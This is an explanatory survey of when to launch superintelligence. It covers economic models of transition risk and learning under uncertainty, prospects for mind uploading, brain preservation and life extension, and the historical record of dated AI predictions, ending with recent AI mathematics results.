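Superintelligence may be dangerous mainly when it is launched, a kind of danger that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. If each new technology carries the same risk however quickly people introduce it, going faster changes only the date of a catastrophe, and stopping before the dangerous technology would be safer. If the yearly risk rises with the square of the speed of progress, going twice as fast doubles the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good safety policy can make speed less dangerous, partly because some precautions, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, cover many experiments at once. They accept that others, such as equipment for each laboratory, do not.

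Their case for speed also concerns progress in all areas. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while other technology speeds up. Humanity could survive at the slower pace, but at the faster one catastrophe is certain. An AI race that leaves alignment research behind would resemble this example more than it resembles general economic growth.

The model also assumes that governments respond sensibly to danger. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first version of the paper, one objection was that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and that getting richer does not remove that fear. Growiec and Prettner (2025) likewise note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a lack of coordination could stop risk from falling as people grow richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that bad enough policy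 could reverse their result.

A different objection from the philosopher David Thorstad, described in a summary of *High Risk, Low Reward*, is that the first version of the model assumed consumption causes the danger, whereas the worst risks plausibly come from new technology. The later model largely avoids this objection by making risk depend directly on technology, but it still depends on somebody turning wealth into effective precautions.

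### Learning before it is too late

In the models discussed so far, the people making the decision know how large the risks are. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a society that is unsure whether a new technology will cause serious harm and learns more over time. Each sector of the economy, such as medicine or banking, can adopt the technology or keep its old one. If disaster strikes, some sectors that have adopted the new technology may be unable to return to the old one.

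The reason to wait is that a sector may get stuck with the new technology once it adopts it. A sector that waits loses some income this year but can still adopt later, when people know more. If every sector could return to its old technology without loss, this reason would disappear.

Suppose a new technology would earn a sector $100 million a year, while the old one earns $50 million. Each year there is a 1% chance of a disaster that leaves the sector stuck with the new technology and the harm it causes. Assume a discount rate of 4%, and productivity growth of 2% a year for the new technology and 1% for the old. According to the formula in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix*, adoption is then worthwhile if the harm would be below about $167 million a year.

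If reassuring evidence halves the chance of disaster, the limit rises to $267 million. Sectors where little could go wrong should therefore adopt first, and others should follow as confidence grows. But if the new technology's productivity grows at 3% instead of 2%, the limit falls from $167 million to $133 million, because the harm grows along with productivity and the sector would be stuck with it forever. A sector that waits can still benefit from that growth.

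According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favour a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors. This approach suits technologies that governments can keep out of some sectors, but a superintelligence able to kill everyone would endanger even the sectors that had never adopted it.

Regulation can also do harm. Gans (2024), who studies how fast society should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain, cites evidence that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a court case or law threatened to extend manufacturers' liability. People may also learn little by waiting if the harms appear only once the technology is in use. In that case, a small, reversible trial may be better than either general adoption or a ban.

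#### The value of an open option

The same reasoning applies to a single launch of superintelligence. Suppose success is worth 100, never launching is worth 30 and extinction is worth 0, and that the system has a 20% chance of being deadly. Launching now is then worth 80 on average.

Now suppose that ten years of research would show for certain whether the system is deadly, and that the total background risk over those years is 1%. People would launch the system if it was safe and stay as they are if it was not, so waiting is worth about 85. The extra value comes from acting on what they learn. If the research showed nothing and made the system no safer, waiting would be worth only 79, slightly less than launching now.

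Competition can remove the advantage of waiting. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan starts from real options theory, which predicts that investors will delay a costly decision when they are very uncertain. The United States and China are instead accelerating their investment in AI, even though they acknowledge that it could end in catastrophe. Tan explains this as a race in which each side fears that the other will move first. Waiting does not preserve a country's options if a rival is certain to launch before the research is finished.

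### Which assumptions change the answer

The four models can each favour haste or delay, but they change sides for different reasons.

| Model | Reasons to hurry | Reasons to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Binder | Other threats to humanity are large, or safety research has stalled | Safety research raises the chance of success faster than other threats build up |
| Jones | AI would greatly lengthen lives, or more wealth keeps making people much better off | People soon have enough wealth, or the yearly risk is too high |
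| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | The danger comes from technologies that already exist, and wealth leads to better safety | The danger comes from launching new technologies too quickly, or safety falls behind |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | People can undo their mistakes | Harm is permanent, and time reveals how likely it is |

A single assumption can matter more than all the others together. In Jones's simple model with a curvature of 1, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% cuts the optimal length of time to run the AI from 40 years to zero. Jones calls both percentages "completely made up", and no experiment can yet distinguish between them. The models are therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate than for choosing a date. For example, evidence that safety research had stalled would weaken Binder's case for waiting even if nobody knew the exact failure risk.

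Spending on safety requires less precise knowledge. If a life is valued at $10 million, a common American estimate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. Jones's *Reducing A.I.’s Existential Risk* (2025) calculates that if the danger is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. In most of the cases it considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year (about $300 billion in the United States) is worthwhile even if the benefits to future generations are ignored.

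In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also conclude from ordinary cost-benefit analysis that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. People who disagree about the best launch date could support this. But the money will buy less safety if Soares is right that some alignment research has to be done one step at a time.

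## Mind uploading, brain preservation and longer lives

On the person-affecting view, a long delay would do much less harm if people now alive could survive it without a superintelligence's help. They might have their minds uploaded to computers, have their brains preserved for later revival, or receive medical treatment that stops them ageing. Any of these would have to become available within a few decades to help most people now alive.

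### From a brain to a program

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their 2008 roadmap after a workshop in Oxford on brain scanning, computing and neuroscience. The route they describe has four main steps:

- Preserve: technicians treat the brain with chemicals that hold its fine structure in place, then cut it into pieces small enough to image.
- Scan: microscopes image every piece. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so the images must show details of around five nanometres.
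- Reconstruct: software traces each neuron through the images, finds the synapses where neurons pass signals to one another, and estimates how each part behaves.
- Simulate: a computer runs the resulting model, together with a simulated body and surroundings.

This kind of scanning destroys the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it would be hard to scan a living brain in enough detail, so a person would normally have to die to be uploaded.

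The computing power needed depends on how much detail the program must include. The table gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for running one human brain at normal speed. The dates show when a computer costing $1 million might be fast enough if 2008 trends continued. The earlier date in each row assumes the faster progress of supercomputers, and the later one assumes the slower progress of ordinary computers.

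| Level of detail | What the program tracks | Operations per second | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | Connections between neurons and when each one fires | 10¹⁸ | 2019 to 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Also electric currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 to 2068 |
| Metabolism | Also the concentrations of many chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2044 to 2087 |
| Protein states | Also the amounts of proteins and how they combine | 10²⁷ | 2052 to 2100 |
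| Single molecules | The position and movement of each molecule | 10⁴³ | 2111 to 2201 |

Participants at the workshop generally agreed that one of the first three levels would be enough, but two thought the first emulations might need to go at least as deep as proteins.

All of them assumed that below some level, the details stop mattering. Ordinary computers have such a level, so a program can imitate an old computer without simulating the electrons in its circuits, because only the stored bits affect the result. If the brain has no such level, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that uploading may be impossible.

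### Brain maps and simulations in 2026

Researchers have mapped every neural connection only in small animals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists about ten maps of a worm with some 300 neurons, and maps of adult fruit flies. The largest finished map covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which have 166,700 neurons. In mice, researchers have reconstructed a cubic millimetre of brain, about 0.2% of the whole. They have also imaged a human sample of the same size, about a millionth of a brain. By the time of the report, they had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

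The cost of mapping neurons has fallen from about $16,500 each for the first worm map, published in 1986, to roughly $100 each for recent maps of small animals. Most of the remaining cost comes from checking the software's tracing by eye, which can take 40 hours or more for one mouse neuron. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a new Google program reduces this work about 80-fold. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete mouse map would take up to 17 years and cost more than $7 billion. Schons now thinks five years and $100 million could be enough. A first human map would still cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices, even if people did almost no checking.

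Brain simulations have come further than the maps might suggest, but they leave out a great deal. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a simplified copy of a fly's brain to a simulated body. The virtual fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the fly cannot form memories because the model has no rules for changing its connections. Programmers have since run versions of a fly's nervous system inside the games Minecraft and Doom. Pinheiro's *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (2026) avoids calling this mind uploading.

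The largest brain simulation, of a human brain, is also one of the crudest. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120th of normal speed. They guessed the wiring from an MRI scan about a million times too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of the real number of synapses. So a simulation can have the right number of neurons but contain almost no information about the person whose brain it represents.

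Data is the main thing researchers lack. A map shows which neurons connect, but not how each one responds to its inputs. To learn that, researchers have to record neurons at work, and nobody has recorded all the neurons in any animal's brain at once. For the worm, the best recordings cover about half of its neurons for a few minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recording of whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, so researchers will have to use small animals to learn how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry.

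Learning is harder still, because seeing how a synapse changes over several days requires imaging it repeatedly in a living brain, and methods sharp enough to show the details destroy the tissue. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes the rules governing these changes as the critical unknown. An emulation without them might behave plausibly for a few minutes, but it could not remember a conversation the next day.

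### From 2045 to centuries away

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that people will be able to upload their minds by 2045. Kenneth Miller, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, argued in 2015 that it would probably take centuries. Schons suggests the late 2040s for a first human emulation, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but allows for an error of 20 to 50 years. The estimate depends on first emulating a small animal successfully. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also suggests a timescale of a few decades.

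Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to turn the uncertainties into a distribution of dates. In this model, uploading arrives once there is a powerful enough computer that the project can afford, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working program. Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times with different random values:

- The required detail centred on electrophysiology, and typically varied by about one level.
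- The computing budget lay between $1 million and $1 billion.
- Serious work on scanning whole brains began within 30 years, and then took around another ten.
- The time needed for the neuroscience varied most, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

The median date for uploading was 2064. Half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% came before 2040. These figures exclude the fifth of runs in which computers never became powerful enough for uploading. Sandberg also assumed that the neuroscience problem can be solved, so the true chance of success by 2064 is below 50%.

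Some of the late dates and failures come from how Sandberg extrapolated the price of computing. Robin Hanson objects in *Computing cost floor soon* that the price in the model approaches a floor by about 2040. An older data set on computer prices gave an earlier median of 2059, but 51% of those runs failed for lack of computing power.

Forecasts differ so much mainly because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. In the 2008 roadmap, emulating protein states instead of spiking neurons takes a billion times the computing power and adds 33 to 58 years. It also changes what a scan has to record. Someone who thinks a wiring diagram is nearly enough can reasonably hope for 2045. Miller thought that an emulation might have to reproduce the brain's machinery down to its molecules, and that present preservation methods might lose some of the necessary information.

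None of the central estimates is very encouraging for people alive today. Sandberg's median is 38 years away, nearly as long as the average personal time horizon. Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains rather than copy a particular person. Faster AI research might help, but Schons doubts it would speed up every stage, because technicians still have to fix, stain and image real tissue.

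Running costs would be another obstacle. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one emulation would occupy about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors and cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. If the price of computing halves every two or three years, the annual cost would take 30 to 45 years to fall to $10,000. An upload could be stored without being run until then, but that would be little better than preserving the brain.

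### Uploads first or AI first

Some people want uploading soon for a different reason. If uploads came before superintelligence, the first minds greater than ours would have started as human beings. They would have human motives and values, and we have long experience of judging which people to trust. Copies of good researchers could then work on AI safety. A society that disliked both a permanent ban on superintelligence and an early launch might find this an attractive alternative.

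Bostrom discussed two difficulties with this plan in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. One is that brain research might produce AI first. Engineers who understood part of how the brain learns could build a system on the same principles long before anyone could copy a whole person. That system might have a brain's abilities without human values, and might be harder to make safe than an AI designed from scratch.

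The other difficulty is that uploads would probably build superintelligence later, so humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions. Suppose that launching superintelligence directly carries a 20% risk of failure, and that the arrival of uploads carries a 5% risk of its own. Uploads would then have to bring the later risk from superintelligence below about 16% to lower the total risk. They might manage this, since they would have more time and perhaps better judgement. But comparing trustworthy uploads with untrustworthy machines leaves out the second transition, which makes the gain look much larger than it is.

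*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts that AGI will arrive within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and that uploading will come only afterwards, so people probably won't be able to choose which comes first. Even with a superintelligence doing the research, uploading would take at least six months and quite possibly more than a year, because cultured neurons need time to mature and the method would have to be tested on a mouse. Emulations would run at most about five times as fast as a person. An hour of an emulation's work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with perhaps $200 for a skilled human. The memo concludes that uploads would be useful mainly if governments had stopped AI development and could keep it stopped.

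A long wait would occur in that same situation, so the objection about competition with AI is not decisive for someone who favours a ban. But Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, and a single emulation would need more than a thousand times that many. Inspectors would have to distinguish a data centre running a person from one training a forbidden AI, and decide which brain research was safe to allow.

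A sudden breakthrough could make uploads themselves a danger. In about a third of Sandberg's runs, neuroscience is the last obstacle. Computers may by then be so cheap that whoever succeeds can run enormous numbers of emulations at once, or run them very fast, which is an example of overhang. Society would have little warning, because the field might have seemed stuck for years. If computing power is the last obstacle instead, emulations of flies and mice would probably give people decades of notice.

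### Would the upload be you?

Someone who hopes to survive a long delay by being uploaded needs the upload both to work and to be them. Sandberg and Bostrom treat these as separate achievements. An individual emulation keeps most of the memories and skills of one particular brain, and behaves more like that brain than like any other. A personal identity emulation is one the original person could rationally care about as their own future self.

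Researchers can test whether an emulation preserves memories by training an animal, scanning its brain and checking whether the emulation remembers the training. No comparable experiment could establish that an uploaded person is the original, because an upload that sincerely believed it was the original would give the same answers whether or not it was right.

Copying makes the problem harder. If a company made two uploads of one woman, both would remember her childhood, but they could not both be strictly identical to her, because they would be two people. Parfit concluded from cases like this that strict identity may not be what matters, and that it may be enough for someone to continue our memories, intentions and character. People who agree can regard uploading as a way to survive, while those who disagree will see it as a death followed by the creation of a new person. On the person-affecting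 view, that creation does nothing to make up for the death.

A convincing imitation would not be enough on either account. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on someone's diary, which could copy the writer's style and opinions but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event the diary left out. A true emulation would recall the event or report having no memory of it.

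An emulation that starts out accurate might not stay that way. The memo on the AI transition notes that common drugs alter memory and emotion by changing the chemistry that affects how neurons adapt. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore wake up as the same person but become less like them over the following months, much as someone might change on a drug they could never stop taking.

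### Preserving the brain

Preserving a brain is far easier than uploading it, because people can leave the scanning and the arguments about identity to the future. The best-tested method for keeping the wiring intact is aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy published in 2015. Technicians pump a fixative through the blood vessels to lock the brain's proteins in place, then add a kind of antifreeze and cool the brain to about −135 °C. The brain turns glassy instead of forming ice, and should keep for centuries.

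The Brain Preservation Foundation gave the method its prize for preserving a rabbit's brain in 2016 and a pig's in 2018. Electron microscope images showed that the connections between neurons were well preserved. This is good evidence that the method preserves structure under laboratory conditions, but weaker evidence about patients who die unexpectedly at home, because a brain begins to deteriorate once blood stops reaching it. The fixative rules out ordinary revival, so the patient would depend on uploading or very advanced repair. Conventional cryonics omits the fixative, which leaves some hope of reviving the tissue itself, but it generally preserves the connections less clearly.

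Nobody has revived a preserved person or read a person's memories from a preserved brain. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What are memories made of?* (2025). The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that a preserved brain's structure would in theory be enough to create a successful emulation. About 70% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections. Their median date for the first human emulation was 2125, much later than Sandberg's or Kurzweil's. If that date is right, preservation would be the only way for most people now alive to become uploads.

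Bostrom's basic timing model can include preservation by giving everyone who dies before the launch some chance of revival if the launch succeeds. In his example where the failure risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. A 5% chance of revival lengthens it only to 9.9 years, a 40% chance to about 15, and a 90% chance to about 41. Preservation therefore has to be quite reliable before it justifies waiting for decades. The 40% from the survey is too high for this purpose because it concerns what is possible in theory. The preserved person would also need somebody to maintain the storage, develop the technology and want to bring them back.

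These figures also assume that everyone uses preservation, but hardly anyone does. Cryonics organisations have stored several hundred people, and a few thousand more have signed up. With so few users, preservation may give some individuals a reason to be patient, but it barely changes the average for people now alive. A government that wanted a long ban could offer free preservation in every hospital, which would at least give dying people something in return for the wait.

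### If medicine stopped people ageing

Longer lives would avoid the question of identity, but medicine would have to slow ageing itself, because curing one disease leaves an old person exposed to the others. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years, so even halving the death rate at every age would add only about eight years to most lives.

Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments would still have to go through clinical trials and would take years to reach most of the world. He thinks a breakthrough against ageing is more likely if AGI is still several decades away, since ordinary research would have more time to produce one.

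But people could change their plans before the treatment arrived. Bostrom imagines that they become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when safety research has made the risk very small. If the overall death rate also fell by 90% after the first five years, as many people would die during the 50-year wait as would die in 9.5 years at today's rate.

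He also considers a more extreme case in which the death rate falls as soon as AGI becomes available, to a level that gives people another 1,400 years on average. At a 3% discount rate the best pause becomes longer, "but not dramatically so", partly because of the early burst of safety progress in his model and partly because of discounting. At 1.5% the pauses are longer, especially for systems that are still very dangerous after the burst.

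His simpler timing formula shows the effect of discounting more clearly. The table again uses a failure risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, and assumes that life after the launch is twice as good as life before it.

| Discount rate | Best wait at today's death rate | Best wait if the death rate has already collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 years | 47 years |
| 1.5% | 7.7 years | 19 years |
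| 3% | 6.7 years | 14 years |

In the last column, medicine has already lengthened people's lives, so a launch does not lengthen them further. The only reason to launch is to make life better, so people should never launch if it would not do that. If it would, they should launch eventually, even if nobody died any more, provided that they discount the future and safety keeps improving.

Wars and engineered pandemics would matter more in such a world, where the death rate would be about 0.07% a year. If a catastrophe that killed everyone had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, people would be more likely to die in it than from all other causes combined. A superintelligence that could prevent it might then be worth launching sooner.

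## The record of dated predictions

Someone who accepts the assumptions of Bostrom's models can work out how long to pause once superintelligence is possible, but still needs to know when that will be. People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since 1950. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018. Enough of the predicted dates have passed to give some idea of how far to trust new predictions.

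### Ninety-five dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to assess this record. They used Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter's database of 257 AI predictions from the literature since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI that could match human thinking. Armstrong converted each date to a single year. He used the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range, and the stated year when a forecaster gave it even odds. Phrases such as "within thirty years" needed judgement, because they could mean either a range or a deadline.

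The forecasters disagreed widely, with gaps of fifty years common and seven dates after 2100. But many of them placed AI a similar number of years ahead. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and so did 13 of the other 33 (39%). One common explanation is that this timing suits forecasters, because it is soon enough to make their work seem important but too late for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers.

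The cluster is fairly weak evidence of such a bias, as Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged, since about two-thirds of the dates lie outside it. A constant distance can also be reasonable. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will put the even-odds date 20 years ahead whether asked in 1990 or 2010.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 predictions whose dates had passed looked much like all the others. They inferred that newer forecasts probably suffered from the same errors. The research project AI Impacts explains a flaw in this reasoning in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. Suppose forecasters in 1990 were evenly split between 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2012 the first two groups had failed, but the third still had eight years to go. Failed forecasts will therefore tend to be short ones, even if nobody's methods have changed,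 so comparing them with the whole set is misleading.

AI Impacts found that people writing before 2000 and people writing later predicted that human-level AI was a similar number of years away. The exceptions were six forecasts from before 1980, all shorter than the overall median of 30 years.

### A mistake in the spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala's most striking conclusion, that experts predicted no differently from anyone else, was based on a mistake. Grace (2016) discovered it because the data were public, and reported it in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had read as "expert" actually recorded whether a forecast relied on an expert's unexplained judgement or on something else, such as a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and several other people therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post with the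 same title, confirmed the mistake and attributed it to a misunderstanding about what the data meant.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by what the forecasters did for a living:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although each is small. People who work on AGI give much earlier dates than other AI researchers. They may know more, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to choose to work on it, and the table doesn't show which explanation is right.

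The database has other weaknesses. In *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed duplicates and other doubtful entries and added a few missing ones, leaving 65 predictions. People who volunteered a date in public tended to give one about ten years earlier than similar people did in surveys, perhaps because people with exciting dates are more likely to publish them. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that about 70% of the 65 came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and one blogger's interview series, so a different search might have found another pattern.

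### The Maes-Garreau law

Some critics suspect that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, called this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. The columnist Michael Shermer, writing in *Scientific American* ("In the Year 9595"), also distrusted anyone who expected the biggest event in history to fall within their own lifetime. He thought human-level AI was centuries away.

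The suspicion matters here because people who want superintelligence soon often hope to benefit from it personally. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. If the law held, most of the predicted dates would have fallen near the forecaster's expected death. Only 12 (22%) came within five years of it.

AI Impacts also tested the law by comparing forecasters' ages with how far ahead they placed AI. Under the law, a forecaster of 30 should place AI about fifty years ahead, and one of 70 only ten or fifteen. In its version of the data, the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.017. The sample is too small to rule out wishful thinking by any particular forecaster, but a forecaster's age is not enough evidence to dismiss an early date as the product of a fear of death.

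### How optimistic were the pioneers?

People often cite the optimism of the 1950s and 1960s as a reason to discount any early date. Some of that optimism was real. Good, a mathematician and former codebreaker, guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the arrival of an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, 16 years later than his first guess.

After reading the original sources, Muehlhauser concluded that later writers often exaggerate the hype. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied ever saying it, and his denial is believable because the journalist made several other mistakes, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Turing said in 1952 that no machine would pass his test of intelligence for at least 100 years (Proudfoot and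 Copeland 2012, *AI's New Promise*).

A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists suggests that the boldest forecasters were not typical. Only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. The 42% were right, since human-level AI had not arrived by 2022.

### Dartmouth, Dreyfus and Kurzweil

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) asked how reliable each of five famous predictions should have seemed when it was made.

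The earliest prediction is in the proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name. In 1955 Minsky, John McCarthy, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend two months of the next summer working on AI. They listed several problems, including how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and expected a significant advance on at least one.

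Armstrong and colleagues think this was a sensible forecast at the time. Some of the four had built working computers or programming tools, so they had direct experience of what machines could do. The four divided the problem into parts and offered simple models of some parts. They also knew that a machine could not search through every possibility, and that everyday language was very different from formal logic.

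The four misjudged which tasks were hard. Understanding a sentence, which any child can do, turned out to be far harder for computers than calculations that only highly skilled people could manage. Because computers could already do those calculations, it had seemed reasonable to expect that they would soon understand sentences too. The four could describe small parts of human thought in formal terms, and assumed that the rest would follow. Rochester's machine, the IBM 701, had about nine kilobytes of memory, so they also assumed that a thinking machine could do without most of what a brain does.

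The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this optimism in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He noticed that researchers repeatedly had an early success, made grand claims, then met unexpected difficulties and were disappointed, and he correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would also end in disappointment. He supported his prediction by pointing out that the programs of the time had no way to deal with the ambiguity of human language, the context people rely on to understand it, or the largely unconscious work of recognising an object.

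But Dreyfus also suggested that digital computers might be near the limit of their abilities, and that nobody could take a direct step towards intelligent machines. He had found real faults in the methods of the 1960s but did not foresee that researchers would invent new methods. Muehlhauser also found his criticisms largely correct, and noted that AI researchers hardly answered them. Anyone in 1965 would have had good reason to trust the computer scientists over a philosopher with no background in computing, but would have been wrong about the pace of progress.

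Unusually, Kurzweil has made enough dated predictions for other people to score. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the world of 2009. Armstrong and colleagues divided this description into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them in random order, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. In 531 judgements, the volunteers rated a statement true or weakly true 42% of the time and false or weakly false 46% of the time, and could not classify the rest.

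For predictions made ten years ahead, 42% is quite good, because many of them were specific. Kurzweil expected, for example, that people would combine idle computers on the internet into virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. He did well mainly because he extrapolated the steady growth in computing power, which had already continued through several changes of technology. He was much worse at assessing his own predictions. Reviews he commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues therefore advise paying more attention to his model than to his judgement. But his later dates for human-level AI and mind uploading depend on his judgement too, because the trend in computing power doesn't show how much power they would need.

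### Dates set too late

Sceptics have made the opposite mistake. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered Kurzweil's claim that people would transcend biology by about 2045. He wrote that, if forced to guess, he would say human-level AI was "a slog of many more centuries or millennia". His main reason was that researchers could not yet answer much easier questions they would probably have to settle first. He added that a field can make exciting progress while still far from its final goal.

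Eliezer Yudkowsky replied under the post that Aaronson was confusing ignorance with knowledge. If nobody knows how to build something, it feels very hard and therefore far away. Yudkowsky argued that flying machines had looked fifty years off or impossible when they were a century away, and still looked that way when they were five years away.

In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), Aaronson conceded that he should have taken seriously the possibility that AI would transform civilisation within a decade or so. He still defended part of his earlier view. Yudkowsky had expected somebody to discover a revolutionary key to AI, but progress came from making neural networks larger, which neither of them had foreseen. Aaronson still knows of no principle from which he could have predicted it. He thinks his mistake was to demand evidence only from people who expected dramatic change, and not from those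 who expected things to stay much the same.

Robin Hanson reached a similar date by a more systematic method. Starting in 2012, he asked about fifteen AI experts how far their own subfields had come towards human ability in the past 20 years. Most of the answers listed in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* are 10% or less. At the same pace, a subfield that covered 5% of the distance in 20 years would need another 380 years, and one that covered 10% would need another 180. Hanson concluded that half the subfields would need roughly two to four centuries.

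Asking people about the past of a field they know well is sensible, but the calculation assumes that the pace of progress will not change. It also assumes, as AI Impacts notes in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, that AI reaches the human level when the median subfield does. The results depend on who answers, too. The answers from Hanson's experts implied a wait of 372 years, while a larger and more systematic survey using the same method implied 36 years.

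The pace of progress can change quickly. In 2013 Claire Cardie estimated, in answer to Hanson, that language processing had come 20% of the way to human-level performance in 20 years. At that pace it would get there in about 2093. Hers was one of the most optimistic answers he received, yet within ten years chatbots were writing school essays.

### Mathematics ahead of schedule

The clearest recent examples of predicted dates that were too late come from mathematics. In 2016, 352 AI researchers answered a survey about when machines would reach various milestones. Their median date for proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal was 2066, according to *Through a Glass Darkly* (Alexander, 2023). When the survey was repeated in 2022, mostly with different people, the median was 2037. In May 2026 an OpenAI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about how often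 points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark is a similar case. Its hardest level, Tier 4, opened in July 2025 with 50 problems, most of them written by professors and postdoctoral researchers who had each spent several weeks on the underlying research. The best model at the time scored about 5%, and Epoch AI warned that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

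The two scores are not from exactly the same test, because Epoch AI corrected 12 of the problems and removed seven in June 2026. Even if Astra had failed all seven, it would still have scored over 80%. Another worry is that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to many of the problems. But when Epoch AI tested an earlier OpenAI model for *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026), the model solved 55% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had never seen and only 25% of those it had seen.

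AI can score well on problems with known answers and still fail to solve many open ones. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models 68 unsolved problems and a budget of $300 for each. Astra solved two, and the others solved none. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research-level mathematics, ran a test in October in which the best system solved nine of ten problems, but all ten had known solutions of at most 12 pages.

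Mathematics may also be a special case, because a computer can check many of the answers. Other tasks have taken longer than expected. The researchers surveyed in 2016 thought AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020, and in 2023 it still had not. How hard people find a task is a poor guide to when a machine will do it. The pioneers at Dartmouth underestimated how hard it would be for machines to do tasks that people find easy, and later experts overestimated how long machines would need for tasks that people find very hard.

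### Why dates go wrong

Armstrong and Sotala compared AI forecasting with a list of conditions under which psychologists have found that experts do well. The only condition it clearly met was that people expect some errors. A weather forecaster makes a prediction every day and learns the next morning whether it was right, while someone who predicted in 2012 that AGI would arrive in 2045 has to wait 33 years to find out and will probably not get a second attempt. Nobody has built AGI before, so there is no earlier case to show how long the last stages take.

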